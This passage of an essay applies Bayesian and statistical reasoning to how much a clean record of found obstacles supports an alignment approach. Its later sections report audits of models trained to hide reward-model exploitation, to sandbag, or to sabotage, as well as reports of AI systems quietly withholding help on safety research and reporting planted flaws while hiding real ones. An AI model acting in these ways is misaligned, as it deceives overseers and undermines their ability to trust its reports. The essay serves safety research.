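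Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample. Ten rival hypotheses each have a probability of 10%, and a background hypothesis is true if and only if one of the first five is true. New evidence rules out the first hypothesis, which lowers the background hypothesis from 50% to 44%. Van Basshuysen treats this drop as further evidence against the four remaining hypotheses that imply the background hypothesis, so each ends up slightly below 10% even though it has lost a rival. But the drop follows from ruling out the first hypothesis, so he counts the same evidence twice. Ordinary updating would raise all nine remaining hypotheses to 11%.

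Van Basshuysen's wider point, that the effect of eliminating a rival theory depends on why it failed, is more convincing. The discovery that eliminates one theory may also count against another. He grants that the argument can raise a theory's probability for people who accept the argument's assumptions, and denies only that it will persuade anyone who already rejected non-empirical evidence.

The version about obstacles largely avoids this objection, because an obstacle is by definition something that makes the approach fail. An empiricist can still question figures like 30% and 0.05, which in alignment are mostly guesses. Dardashti and Hartmann reply to a similar complaint about Bayesian models in general. They say that a model is only as good as its assumptions, but that people who use one have to state those assumptions openly, so others can criticize them.

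Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the formal argument doesn't guarantee more than a negligible rise in a theory's probability. According to Dawid, Menon holds that the support is significant only for people whose initial beliefs about the number of alternatives are "gerrymandered", or implausibly tuned. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the necessary beliefs are plausible in a successful research field.

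Menon's concern also applies to obstacles. In the example, someone who is 95% sure that the search is hard gains only four percentage points of confidence from the absence of known obstacles. Dawid's reply is less helpful here because alignment has no successes at superhuman scale to justify more favourable starting beliefs. Dardashti and Hartmann instead defend small amounts of indirect evidence as a reason to keep working on a theory. They distinguish between confirming a theory, which might mean raising its probability from 1% to 5%, and accepting it, which should require a probability above 50%. Developers should probably require a much higher probability than that before relying on an approach.

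Dawid (2020), in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, argues that anyone who takes this sort of evidence seriously has a reason to pursue rival research programmes rather than suppress them. Similarly, people who cite the absence of known obstacles in support of an alignment approach have a reason to fund more attempts to break it.

### When there is no argument on either side

An approach with no known obstacle may also have no known argument that it works. In *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, Eva and Hartmann (2017) show how the lack of a known argument for a claim can count against it. They adapt the No Alternatives Argument, replacing the number of alternatives with the number of good arguments that exist for a claim, whether or not anyone has found them. The more good arguments exist, the more likely the claim is to be true, and the less likely people are to have found none. If people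 don't know how many exist, finding none should lower their confidence in the claim. People reason this way when they leave a fan on overnight because they know of no good reason to think it dangerous.

But they may not know of a good argument that the fan is safe, either. Eva and Hartmann warn that someone who considers only the missing arguments on one side is usually guilty of "selective epistemic vision". They make an exception for cases where it is legitimate to ignore one side, and take an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, who wrote that what people normally mean by a proof that green goblins don't exist is just that there is no good reason to suppose they do.

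In an addendum to his paper, Menon denies that Eva and Hartmann's case is analogous to the No Alternatives Argument. But their result follows from their own conditions, so it applies to a particular case if those conditions fit, whether or not the analogy holds.

Alignment does not seem to be one of the exceptions, because people can give arguments that an approach will work. Security mindset, the strictest of the five standards of caution, requires an explicit argument of this kind. Christiano became a bit more optimistic because he saw no good reason to think alignment impossible. By the same reasoning, if nobody has a good argument that a particular approach will succeed, people should be less optimistic about it.

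In the earlier example, a clean record raised an approach's chance of having no obstacles to 47%. Suppose researchers have also looked for a convincing argument that the approach will scale, and have not found one. They had a 40% chance of finding such an argument if it will scale, and a 5% chance of being convinced by a mistaken one if it won't. If the results of this search and the search for obstacles are independent given whether the approach will scale, its chance of success falls from 47% to 36%, which cancels about two thirds of the gain from the clean record.

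The probability falls less if good arguments are hard to find even for approaches that work. With chances of 10% and 1% instead of 40% and 5%, it falls only to 44%. These lower figures may be more realistic, given how difficult it is to prove anything about large neural networks. But if that difficulty explains the lack of an argument, it might also keep people from finding the obstacles.

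## Estimating obstacles that nobody has thought of

When researchers estimate how likely their search was to find an obstacle, they work from failures they have already thought of. The obstacle that makes the approach fail may not be among them.

### An incomplete list

When people apply Bayes' theorem to a set of rival hypotheses, the probabilities have to add up to 100%, so anyone who applies it to a list of specific hypotheses assumes that one of them is true.

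*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) gives an example of what can go wrong. A food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five dishes test positive. The probability of that result is one in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and about three in 10,000 for a careless one. If the inspector thought the two equally likely beforehand, she should now favour "careless" by more than three million to one.

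But five infected dishes out of five would be very surprising even in a careless kitchen, and it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated, which would fully explain the result. Under the standard rules she can't consider this, because a hypothesis outside the original list has a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

An alignment researcher can make the same mistake. Suppose she gives an approach a 30% chance of scaling and splits the other 70% between two obstacles, A and B. If a search then rules out both, she has to be certain that the approach will scale. The formula for updating on a clean record uses just two hypotheses, which together cover everything: the approach will scale, or it has an obstacle of some kind. This looks safer, but an incomplete list of obstacles still affects the estimate of d, the detection probability.

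### The catch-all

In 1970 the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony proposed adding a catch-all hypothesis, which is that the truth is something nobody has listed yet. Suppose the researcher gives 30% to "will scale", 20% to each of the two known obstacles, A and B, and 30% to the catch-all. If a search rules out A and B but could not have found any other obstacle, the chance that the approach will scale rises to 50%, rather than the 100% it would reach without a catch-all. If she had given the catch-all only 5% and divided the other 65% between A and B, the same search would have raised the chance to 86%.

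The result now depends heavily on a number that she has no obvious way to choose. The catch-all is also broader than the blind share, which covers only obstacles that no method in use can find. The catch-all includes obstacles that nobody has listed but that an experiment may well reveal.

The catch-all also predicts nothing definite. Contaminated strips would make every dish test positive, but "some other explanation" doesn't imply any particular number of positives. To update on evidence, people need to know how probable that evidence is under each hypothesis. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon called that question "utterly intractable" for the catch-all, because answering it would mean predicting the future history of science. Shimony himself advised against giving the catch-all a number.

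### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn turned Shimony's idea into a set of rules that they call open-minded Bayesianism. For the food inspector it works in three stages:

1. At the start she gives the catch-all a probability τ, which she leaves unspecified except that it lies between 0 and 1. The two named hypotheses share the remaining 1 − τ equally.
2. When the five positive results come in, she updates by Bayes' theorem. She can't calculate the new probability of either named hypothesis, because both depend on τ and on how well the catch-all predicted the results. But the unknown quantities cancel when she divides one probability by the other, so she can still say that "careless" is over three million times as probable as "careful".
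3. When she thinks of contaminated strips, she takes that hypothesis out of the catch-all, a step the philosopher John Earman called "shaving off". The original τ splits into a probability for the new hypothesis and a smaller remainder for the new catch-all. She sets the new hypothesis's starting probability as if she had thought of it before the meal, and then applies the old test results to it.

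If all three named hypotheses start out equally probable, contamination ends up 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. The rule preserves every ratio among the old hypotheses, so the ratio between "careless" and "careful" doesn't change. But assuming one of the named hypotheses is true, the probability of "careless" falls from near certainty to about 0.03%, even though the inspector hasn't tested another dish.

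Wenmackers and Romeijn also describe a "silent" version, in which she never mentions τ and makes every judgement conditional on the truth being on her current list. They recommend using this version most of the time and bringing the catch-all back only when a new hypothesis turns up.

They openly accept the main drawback, that their rules guide belief only if the truth is among the hypotheses under consideration. Alignment researchers could use the rules to work out which known obstacle is most likely to defeat an approach, or how likely the approach is to scale compared with being defeated by each of those obstacles. But they could not work out the probability that the approach will scale, which is what a developer wants to know.

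### When new hypotheses never stop coming

If an ordinary Bayesian gives the true hypothesis a probability above zero, their predictions will almost certainly converge on the correct ones as data accumulate. An open-minded Bayesian can also add new hypotheses along the way. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) shows that, once the true hypothesis has been added, this convergence is still guaranteed if new hypotheses eventually stop arriving, but can fail if they don't.

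Their counterexample is a fair coin. Somebody has already proposed that the coin is fair, but people keep proposing new hypotheses. Each new one fits all the tosses so far perfectly, because its inventor has seen them, and predicts that the next toss is biased. The first new hypothesis starts with half of the catch-all's probability, the second with a quarter, the third with an eighth, and so on.

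That isn't enough to stop new hypotheses from dominating the predictions. If the coin is fair, any particular sequence of 20 tosses has a probability of about one in a million, while a hypothesis made to fit that sequence gives it a probability of 1. Even if the new hypothesis starts out 1,000 times less probable than "fair", it ends up about 1,000 times more probable. If the gaps between new hypotheses are long enough, each one becomes the most probable when it is added and distorts the prediction for the next toss, so the predictions never settle at 50%. Earman had worried about the opposite problem, that hypotheses added late would start with too little probability to catch up.

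Sterkenburg and de Heide's repair gives a new hypothesis no credit for data that came in before anyone proposed it. They treat it as if it had predicted those data exactly as well as the person's own forecasts did, so it enters the comparison with only its starting probability and can gain more only by predicting later data well. Together with the limit on what people can take from the catch-all, this restores the guarantee for predictions of the next outcome. Whether the guarantee also holds for predictions about the whole future is an open question. The repair also doesn't specify when a new hypothesis is worth adding. Sterkenburg and de Heide note that people would normally look for one only when the data fit the existing list badly.

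Under this rule, the five positive tests would not count as evidence that the strips were contaminated. The inspector would have to run another test, for instance on food she knows to be clean. That seems too strict in her case, since the surprising result was a good reason to suspect the strips. But the rule is sensible when people can easily invent explanations for whatever has happened. For example, the explanation that a system behaved well only because it recognized the tests fits any clean record perfectly. A critic who proposes it afterwards should get credit mainly for new predictions, such as that the system will behave worse when testers disguise the tests.

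### Knowing something about the unknown

De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, thinks philosophers have been too quick to call the catch-all unusable. The usual objection is that you can't give a probability to "something else" without knowing what else there is. But suppose someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel, a collection of poems or something else. If the friend who gave it loves experimental literature, "something else" may be the most likely of the three. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many earlier theories have failed can be confident that nobody has formulated the right theory yet, without having any idea what it says.

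Specific hypotheses can be just as hard to assess. The recipient may have no idea whether a novel is more likely than poems, and scientists often can't tell which of two well-understood theories the evidence favours. If this difficulty were a reason not to assign probabilities, it would rule out much of what people use Bayesian methods for.

On de Canson's account, when the recipient learns about short stories, they divide "something else" into "short stories" and "something else still", just as someone might divide "poems" into verse and prose poems. This doesn't add a new region to the space of possibilities. The catch-all is then an ordinary hypothesis that people haven't yet examined in detail. In standard probability theory, people who have a probability for "novel or poems" must also have one for its negation, so the catch-all was there from the beginning.

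This answers the objection that nobody could ever have grounds for assigning the catch-all a probability, but it doesn't supply those grounds in any given case. De Canson's examples suggest looking for indirect evidence, such as how often people in the same position have overlooked something important.

### The history of overlooked theories

Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, argued in a 2006 book that scientists who choose the most promising theory available routinely fail to conceive of others that their successors will accept (summarized in Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023, *Conceiving the Inconceivable*). He calls these other theories unconceived alternatives. The evidence at the time supported them about as well as the theory that scientists chose. Since this has happened repeatedly, Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing such alternatives too.

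For example, in 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem asked whether anyone would dare to assert that light must be either particles or a wave, and that no other hypothesis was imaginable. Quantum physics later described light in a way that fits neither picture, so an experiment that ruled out one would not have proved the other.

A common reply is that the past is a poor guide to the present. Fahrbach makes a similar reply in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science* to the related argument that today's successful theories are probably false because so many earlier ones were. Science has grown exponentially, so most scientific work is recent, while the discarded theories come mainly from the small early part. If the same is true of overlooked alternatives, today's much larger and better-equipped community may be missing fewer of them. This reply has some force in mature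 sciences, but less in alignment, a young field whose approaches are meant for systems that don't exist yet.

Mizrahi argues in *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections* that philosophers have regularly failed to think of serious objections to their own positions. If Stanford's reasoning is sound, then his scepticism about scientific theories, itself a philosophical position, probably faces serious objections that nobody has thought of, and so isn't worthy of belief. At most this is a problem for the sceptic, since it doesn't show that scientists have thought of everything. An obstacle is also much more like an objection than like a rival theory, so if philosophers do have this record, alignment researchers have reason to worry.

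Rowbottom argues in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives* that the challenge works without any inference from past to present. A theory can be highly probable only if its rivals, taken together, are improbable given the evidence. Anyone who calls a theory highly probable should therefore be able to say why that probability wouldn't drop sharply if all the unknown rivals were discovered. Similarly, someone who is very confident that an alignment approach will scale should be able to say why discovering the unknown obstacles wouldn't sharply reduce that confidence, and it isn't enough to say that nobody has thought of any.

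New ideas can also change what people take the evidence to be. In one of Rowbottom's invented cases, archaeologists find murals of ducks in ancient temples and conclude that ducks were sacred. Then someone discovers the remains of an unknown animal, the rabbit, and an archaeologist realizes that the murals could equally well show rabbits. Similarly, testers who have interpreted a model's many polite refusals as signs of good values might have to reinterpret them if someone thinks of another explanation.

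### When "something else" is a reason for doubt

Nobody can rule out every unknown possibility, so the mere chance of one can't always be a reason to withhold belief. Criminal courts face this problem when a defence lawyer argues that something else happened but doesn't say what. Jellema (2022), in *Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives*, argues that this creates reasonable doubt only if there is good reason to think a plausible scenario was overlooked. The reason could be, for example, that the police investigated only one suspect, or that the prosecution's and the defence's stories both contain jumps in time that make no sense.

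Writers who put a figure on proof beyond reasonable doubt have suggested 90%, 95% or even 99%. Jellema doesn't think a court can reach such a figure by giving "something else" a probability and weighing it against the prosecution's story, because nobody can say how well an unknown story would explain the evidence. But a court can often judge whether it has probably missed one. If it has good reason to think so, guilt is not proven, however much better the prosecution's story is than the known alternatives. Jellema lists four things that bear on the question:

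- how thorough, imaginative and open-minded the investigation was;
- how well the known scenarios explain the facts, since a list of poor explanations suggests that a better one is missing;
- how good the evidence is, because scarce evidence gives investigators little guidance and a mass of poor evidence can mislead them;
- how difficult the case is, either because it is complex or because it is disturbing enough to bias the investigators.

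Jellema rejects the legal philosopher Amalia Amaya's earlier proposal that a list of scenarios is good enough if the investigators behaved responsibly. In one of two invented cases, a lazy and biased detective arrives at a jewellery shop where the staff are already holding the robber. He confesses, and the staff show her camera footage of the robbery. She takes a few sloppy statements and leaves. In the other case, a clever and hard-working detective has a plausible murder suspect but also conflicting witnesses, possibly misleading traces and many unexplored leads. She has tried hard to think of another explanation and failed. Only the lazy detective is entitled to believe that she has missed nothing.

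Alignment researchers who say they tried hard and found no obstacle are usually in the second detective's position. Their effort is some evidence that there is none, but the systems are complicated and nobody fully understands why they behave as they do. Jellema adds that higher stakes typically call for better evidence that the list is complete.

### Estimating unseen failures from a record

Jellema's criteria give reasons for doubt but no numbers. If testers have recorded the results of many separate trials, two standard statistical methods can provide numbers.

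The first is the Good–Turing estimator, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose testers have recorded 40 failures of an AI system and sorted them into kinds, and 8 of those kinds have turned up exactly once. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is

number of kinds seen once / number of recorded failures = 8/40 = 20%

To see why, suppose we remove one of the 40 failures from the record at random. Eight of the 40 were the only ones of their kind, so there is a 20% chance that the other 39 include none of the same kind. The 41st failure should have about the same chance of being a new kind. At that rate, there is about a 67% chance that at least one of the next five failures will be of a new kind.

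With only 40 failures, the 20% could easily be off by ten percentage points. The estimate also depends on how the testers sort the failures. If they paired up the 8 kinds seen once into 4 broader kinds, each of those would have been seen twice and the estimate would fall to zero. It is also only an estimate of how often new kinds of failure will occur, not of how many there are or how much harm they could do. A rare kind of failure hardly affects it, even if that failure would be catastrophic.

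If testers see no failures in n trials, they can use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, for example, that limit is about 1%. The rule works because a system that fails in a fraction r of trials has a (1 − r)ⁿ chance of getting through n trials without failing. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, that chance is about 5%.

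The 95% means that if the true rate were above 1%, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that chance also depends on what people believed before the test. A limit of 1% is weak for a heavily used system, since a million uses could still include 10,000 failures. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 3 million clean trials. Christiano worried about a system that might behave badly in one of every quadrillion decisions, and ruling out a rate that low would take 3 quadrillion clean trials.

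Neither method accounts for failures that testers saw but didn't recognize, although testers can estimate how many they miss by planting known flaws. Both methods also assume that future cases are independent draws from the same source as past ones, so 300 small variations on one prompt provide much less evidence than 300 separate trials. It would be a mistake to apply Good–Turing to a list of obstacles that researchers thought up, because people start with the obvious ones or deliberately look for something new, so the list isn't a random sample.

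The assumption is hardest to defend when the future cases involve a more capable system, which may do things that no tested system could. Three hundred trials of today's system without a failure put an upper bound on its failure rate under similar conditions, but not on its successor's.

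## Measuring how good a search for obstacles is

The strength of a clean record as evidence depends on the detection probability, d, which people usually have to guess. They can estimate it by testing the search on problems that are known to be there. *Software Quality* credits this technique to Harlan Mills, who described it in a 1972 report for IBM. One member of a test team inserts a known number of faults into a program, and the other members then find as many faults as they can. The share of the planted faults that they find is an estimate of the share of all faults that they find.

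### Planted flaws

Suppose someone plants 20 flaws in a program, and testers find 12 of them along with 6 that were already there. They found 60% of the planted flaws. If they also found 60% of the original flaws, the program started with about 10 of those, and about 4 remain.

Suppose the testers find 18 of the 20 planted flaws and no natural ones. This puts d near 0.9 if the program has one natural flaw, and higher if it has several, because finding any of them would end the clean record. Under the updating formula, a d of 0.9 raises the chance that there is no flaw from 30% to 81%. But 20 planted flaws are a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 68% to 99%, so the chance that there is no flaw could be anywhere from 57% to 97%.

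These estimates hold only if the planted flaws are representative of the real ones, an assumption that Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* states explicitly. Planted flaws may well be easier to find. If testers are only half as likely to find a natural flaw as a planted one, the first example has about 20 natural flaws, of which 14 remain. In the second example, d is 0.45, and the clean record raises the chance of no flaw to 44% instead of 81%. People also plant only the kinds of flaw they can think of, so a high score on planted flaws is little evidence that the blind share is small.

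Two groups of searchers can sometimes estimate how many flaws remain without planting any. Cook explains that if one tester finds 20 bugs, the program could have 20 or hundreds, but the overlap with a second tester's findings can help narrow this down. In an example from Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count*, people outside the company find 20 bugs, including 4 of the 20 that its own testers found. This suggests that the outsiders detect about 20% of all bugs, so the total is about 100 and 64 are still unknown.

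The estimate is too low if both groups tend to notice the same things. With 16 shared bugs instead of 4, the same calculation gives a total of only 25, but the overlap might just mean that the two groups think alike. The method also doesn't work when neither group has found anything, since there are no finds to compare. Testing those groups would require planted flaws, or real flaws that somebody else already knows about.

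### Audits of models with hidden objectives

AI researchers now plant flaws in language models and ask other people to find them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to hide this. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the three stages of training. The model first learned from invented documents about 52 such biases, including a supposed preference for answers that recommend films. It then learned to exploit all but a few of these biases, which the researchers held back to test whether it had picked up a general aim of pleasing reward models. Finally, it learned to resist questions designed to make it confess.

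*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. That suggests a d of about 0.75, but with only four teams, the result is consistent with anything from 0.19 to 0.99. All four teams also studied the same model, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would do with a different hidden objective. They didn't have to distinguish the model from harmless ones built to look suspicious, so the exercise provides little evidence of how often they would raise false alarms.

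The detection rate can differ even between a target and a close copy of it. The 2025 replication planted the same objective in another language model. Two simple prompting techniques almost never worked on the copy, though they had exposed something about the original in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts.

AI systems can repeat an audit many times, which people can't do once they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI auditor found the original model's objective in 13% of attempts. It often fixated on its first ideas. Running many auditors in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. If the attempts had been independent, four of them would have had a 43% chance of at least one success. So the parallel auditors probably made many of the same mistakes, or the system that combined their findings didn't always identify the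 right answer.

*AuditBench* covers a much wider range of targets: 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. An AI auditor investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. Averaged over different sets of tools, the auditor's success rate ranged from 22% to 51%, depending on how the researchers had trained the model to have the behaviour and to hide it. The best tool raised the average across all models to 58%, but tools that helped with the easier models often made the auditor worse on the harder ones. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which models best resemble future AI systems, so they recommend testing auditing tools on many kinds of model. They also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge naturally, because narrow training leaves recognizable traces inside a model.

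Planted flaws can also be unusually hard to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models, two of which performed below their real ability on some tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors. At first the auditors classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two underperformers and accusing all three harmless models. They got two right after they were allowed to train the models. Taylor and colleagues think that deliberately trained underperformance may be harder to detect than the accidental kind. They also think that ten models, across a practice round and the main game, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

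Auditors did much better against models that did not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. A person working with an AI auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The AI auditor's own reports and scores singled out only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence against the others got lost in summaries of thousands of conversations. This is good evidence that the audit can catch open sabotage, but little evidence about whether it can catch concealed sabotage.

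### Flaws planted in safety research

A search for obstacles usually examines an argument or a set of experiments, and not just a model's behaviour. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often auditors find flaws in such work. A researcher ran ten AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions that reached misleading conclusions. These contained 33 planted flaws, 17 of them major, meaning that nobody could reach the right conclusion without correcting them.

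Twenty-five human auditors carried out 104 audits. They had 90 minutes for each, full records of the research, AI assistance and the option of running their own experiments. On average, an auditor who examined sabotaged work fully identified 17% of its flaws. Together, the human audits fully identified 14 of the 33 flaws. The best AI auditor, Claude Fable 5.1, fully identified 32% of the flaws in an average audit, although it couldn't run experiments.

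Thirteen of the flaws were not fully identified by any human or AI, and five of the major ones were not even partially identified. If a real search were unable to find five in 17 obstacles, further audits of the same kind could never raise a 30% chance of success above 59%, even if they all found nothing. But better methods might find the missed flaws, so these results show only what these auditors overlooked.

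The auditors thought sabotage more likely than not in 55% of audits of sabotaged work, but also in 35% of audits of honest work. If a piece of research initially had a 30% chance of being honest, the formula with false alarms raises that to only 38% after an auditor clears it.

These figures come from one expert saboteur who knew the honest results and was trying to avoid detection. Ordinary mistakes may be easier to find. The saboteur also had to attack all but one of the experiments they were given, whereas a real saboteur could choose the most promising targets. In the two attacks that the saboteur expected to be hardest to catch, no auditor identified any of the flaws. A detection rate averaged over all planted flaws can therefore greatly overstate how often auditors would find flaws planted by an opponent who chooses where to attack.

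### Who does the searching

Designers are poorly placed to test their own work. In *Schneier's Law*, the security expert Bruce Schneier says that anyone, from a clueless amateur to the best cryptographer, can create an algorithm that they can't break themselves, an idea he traces back to Charles Babbage in 1864. Designers also tend to repair a scheme until they can no longer break it, so they won't know of any flaws in the version they publish, even if it still has some. The same is true in Christiano's game if one person plays both builder and breaker. In 2025, outside testers defeated most of a set of published defences for language models.

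Having outsiders use a system and report what goes wrong isn't enough. In *Security in the Real World*, Schneier says no amount of beta testing will find a security flaw. Ordinary safety engineering deals with random faults, but a secure system has to withstand someone who makes exactly the wrong thing fail at exactly the wrong time. So even after years of normal use, d might be close to zero for an obstacle that appears only when an AI system deliberately exploits it.

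Prizes can give outsiders a reason to attack, but an unclaimed prize is hard to interpret because people who try and fail often don't say so. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of finding an existing flaw, five attempts would find it 41% of the time, and 50 would find it more than 99% of the time. Organizers could partly solve this by asking people to register before they start. They also need a judge who can tell whether a reported flaw is real, which is easier for a broken program than for a disputed argument about future AI. Paying for every reported flaw would encourage false alarms. Shenoy and colleagues didn't pay their auditors according to success or test whether a bonus would have improved the results.

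Adding searchers helps most when they make different mistakes. In Shenoy and colleagues' study, a single human audit scored 25% on the major flaws, counting one point for fully identifying a flaw and half a point for partly identifying it. Taking the best result for each flaw raised the score to 38% with two audits and 45% with three. If the audits had been independent, the scores would have been about 44% and 58%. The shortfall could mean that the auditors thought alike, or that some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Most of the auditors also started from the same two AI-written reports on each experiment, which may have steered them towards the same suspicions.

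Splitting up the time seems to have helped. Three separate 30-minute audits together scored 39% on the major flaws, compared with 25% for a single 90-minute audit. People and AI systems also caught partly different flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two that no person identified even partially, while people fully identified one that every AI auditor missed. Anyone planning another search could use planted flaws in this way to choose a team that tends to miss different flaws from the first team.

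### Confidence from removing doubts

A measured detection rate doesn't show which possible obstacles the searchers considered. Safety engineers can record this in an assurance case, a structured argument they often write to connect claims about a system to the evidence for them. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein proposed judging confidence in a claim by the doubts identified and removed, an approach now called eliminative argumentation. If engineers have identified n doubts and removed i of them, their confidence is "i out of n". This isn't a probability, so three out of four doesn't mean a 75% chance that the claim is true.

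One of their examples is a keypad for entering settings on a medical device. The claim is that its markings are unambiguous, and the evidence is two clean records: experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguities, and logs from user trials show no errors. Engineers then ask what could make this evidence worthless. For the review, they identify two doubts:

- the experts may have examined an old version of the design;
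- the review may have been deficient, in which case finding no ambiguities would give no confidence.

For the user trials, they identify four:

- the logs may be inaccurate;
- there may have been too few trials;
- the users may have been atypical;
- the conditions may have been atypical.

In the example, the engineers remove all the doubts except those about atypical users and conditions, so their confidence is four out of six. They remove the doubt about the review's quality by showing that the review followed accepted practice. Alignment researchers could answer the same doubt with a measured detection rate.

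On these definitions, people have no confidence in a claim if they have removed none of the doubts they identified about it, and total confidence if they have removed all of them. A claim for which nobody has identified any doubts scores zero out of zero, which fits both descriptions. But the method is based on the principle that a claim is justified only to the extent that people have eliminated reasons for doubting it, which suggests they should have no confidence in this case. Even a successful test adds no confidence until someone explains which doubt it removes.

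The philosopher Stephen Toulmin took nearly the opposite view. According to *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012), he thought that people who can't think of a rebuttal to a claim don't have to qualify it, or can even call it certain. That may be reasonable for everyday claims that people understand well, but for a new alignment approach, an empty list of doubts more likely means that nobody has tried to list any.

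Counting doubts has a weakness, since an engineer could improve the score by listing and removing trivial ones. Goodenough and colleagues also accept that nobody will ever identify every doubt. Their keypad example includes the possibility of unidentified design errors as a separate doubt, much like the catch-all hypothesis. They care less about the total than about which doubts remain, because engineers can decide whether those are serious enough to need more work.

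The method may also improve the search. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes asking engineers to argue that their system is unsafe. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what you are already arguing, then helps them find flaws.

### AI systems as searchers

Shenoy and colleagues tested nine AI auditors and found that more capable models generally identified more of the planted flaws. Searches for obstacles may therefore improve as AI improves, but people still have to judge the results.

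In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that some kinds will be much easier to automate than others. People have a good record of judging work they can check by experiment or by formal methods such as mathematical proof. He contrasts this with "conceptual" research, such as philosophy and forecasting, where people can only think about a claim and argue over it, and often disagree for a long time. Much alignment research is experimental, but Carlsmith counts some of it as conceptual, including work on how AI could become dangerous and on approaches that nobody can test yet.

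If people can confirm an obstacle by experiment or proof, they don't have to trust the AI system that reported it. They can also plant similar flaws and measure how many the system finds. An obstacle that exists only as a story about future AI is harder to confirm, so false alarms are harder to filter out. People could also plant errors in arguments, but only errors they already know how to recognize.

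When an AI system reports no obstacle, people have no finding to check. Carlsmith distinguishes between judging a piece of work directly and judging the process that produced it. Here people must rely mainly on judging the process, for example by testing whether the system finds planted flaws or by examining it with interpretability tools. But a system trying to help an unsafe approach succeed could report the planted flaws and withhold a real one.

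AI systems can search poorly without pursuing a secret plan. They may tell researchers what they want to hear, or do less than they could. Shenoy and colleagues cite a 2026 OpenAI report that found AI systems withholding help in the company's internal safety research without disclosing it. GPT-6 Astra also completed fewer coding tasks presented as safety research than otherwise matched tasks that weren't. Shenoy and colleagues cite another 2026 study that found no spontaneous sabotage of safety research in the settings it tested. A detection rate measured on ordinary software might therefore overstate the rate at which the same system would find obstacles to an alignment approach, even if the tasks were equally difficult.

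Carlsmith suggests automating experimental alignment research first and using it to develop better ways of judging conceptual work. For example, AI systems could run many experiments on debate and other methods that help people evaluate arguments. He leaves open how much such methods will help.

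## What stronger searches found in cryptography and mathematics

Cryptography has a long record of flaws that nobody planted. Cryptographers can rarely prove that a system is secure, so they publish its design, invite others to attack it, and trust it more the longer it holds up. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote in a joint statement that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Attackers keep publishing for years after people start relying on a system, so we can count how often systems with no known flaws turned out to have them.

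### Sixty-nine systems in one competition

In 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) posted 69 complete submissions to its competition for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attackers who have large quantum computers. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) counts the submissions that researchers had broken by November 2023.

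He counted a system as broken if someone had publicly shown that the smallest version its designers proposed was easier to break than AES-128, a standard cipher with a 128-bit key. NIST had set AES-128's security as the minimum. If it was unclear whether an attack met this threshold, he counted the system as unbroken, so his failure rates are lower bounds. Not every break was practical. Researchers had demonstrated attacks on 20 of the broken systems, and some of those attacks took seconds, but EMBLEM missed the threshold by a factor of only about 128, and breaking it would still be far beyond any real attacker.

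Bernstein compared three groups: all 69 submissions, the 48 that nobody had publicly broken by the end of the first round, and the 28 that NIST selected for the second round in January 2019. The last row of the table follows from his counts.

| Group | Systems | Broken by end of round one | Broken by November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 21 | 33 (48%) |
| Unbroken after round one | 48 | 0 | 12 (25%) |
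| Selected by NIST | 28 | 0 | 10 (36%) |
| Unbroken but not selected | 20 | 0 | 2 (10%) |

Attackers broke 21 of the 33 systems known to be breakable in the first round, so the detection probability d was about 0.64. No break is known for 52% of all the submissions. Among those that survived the round, the share is 75%, which is what the updating formula gives for that d. Both d and the 75% are probably too high, because more of the survivors may be breakable. If ten more are, d was 0.49, and 54% of the systems that survived the first round were sound.

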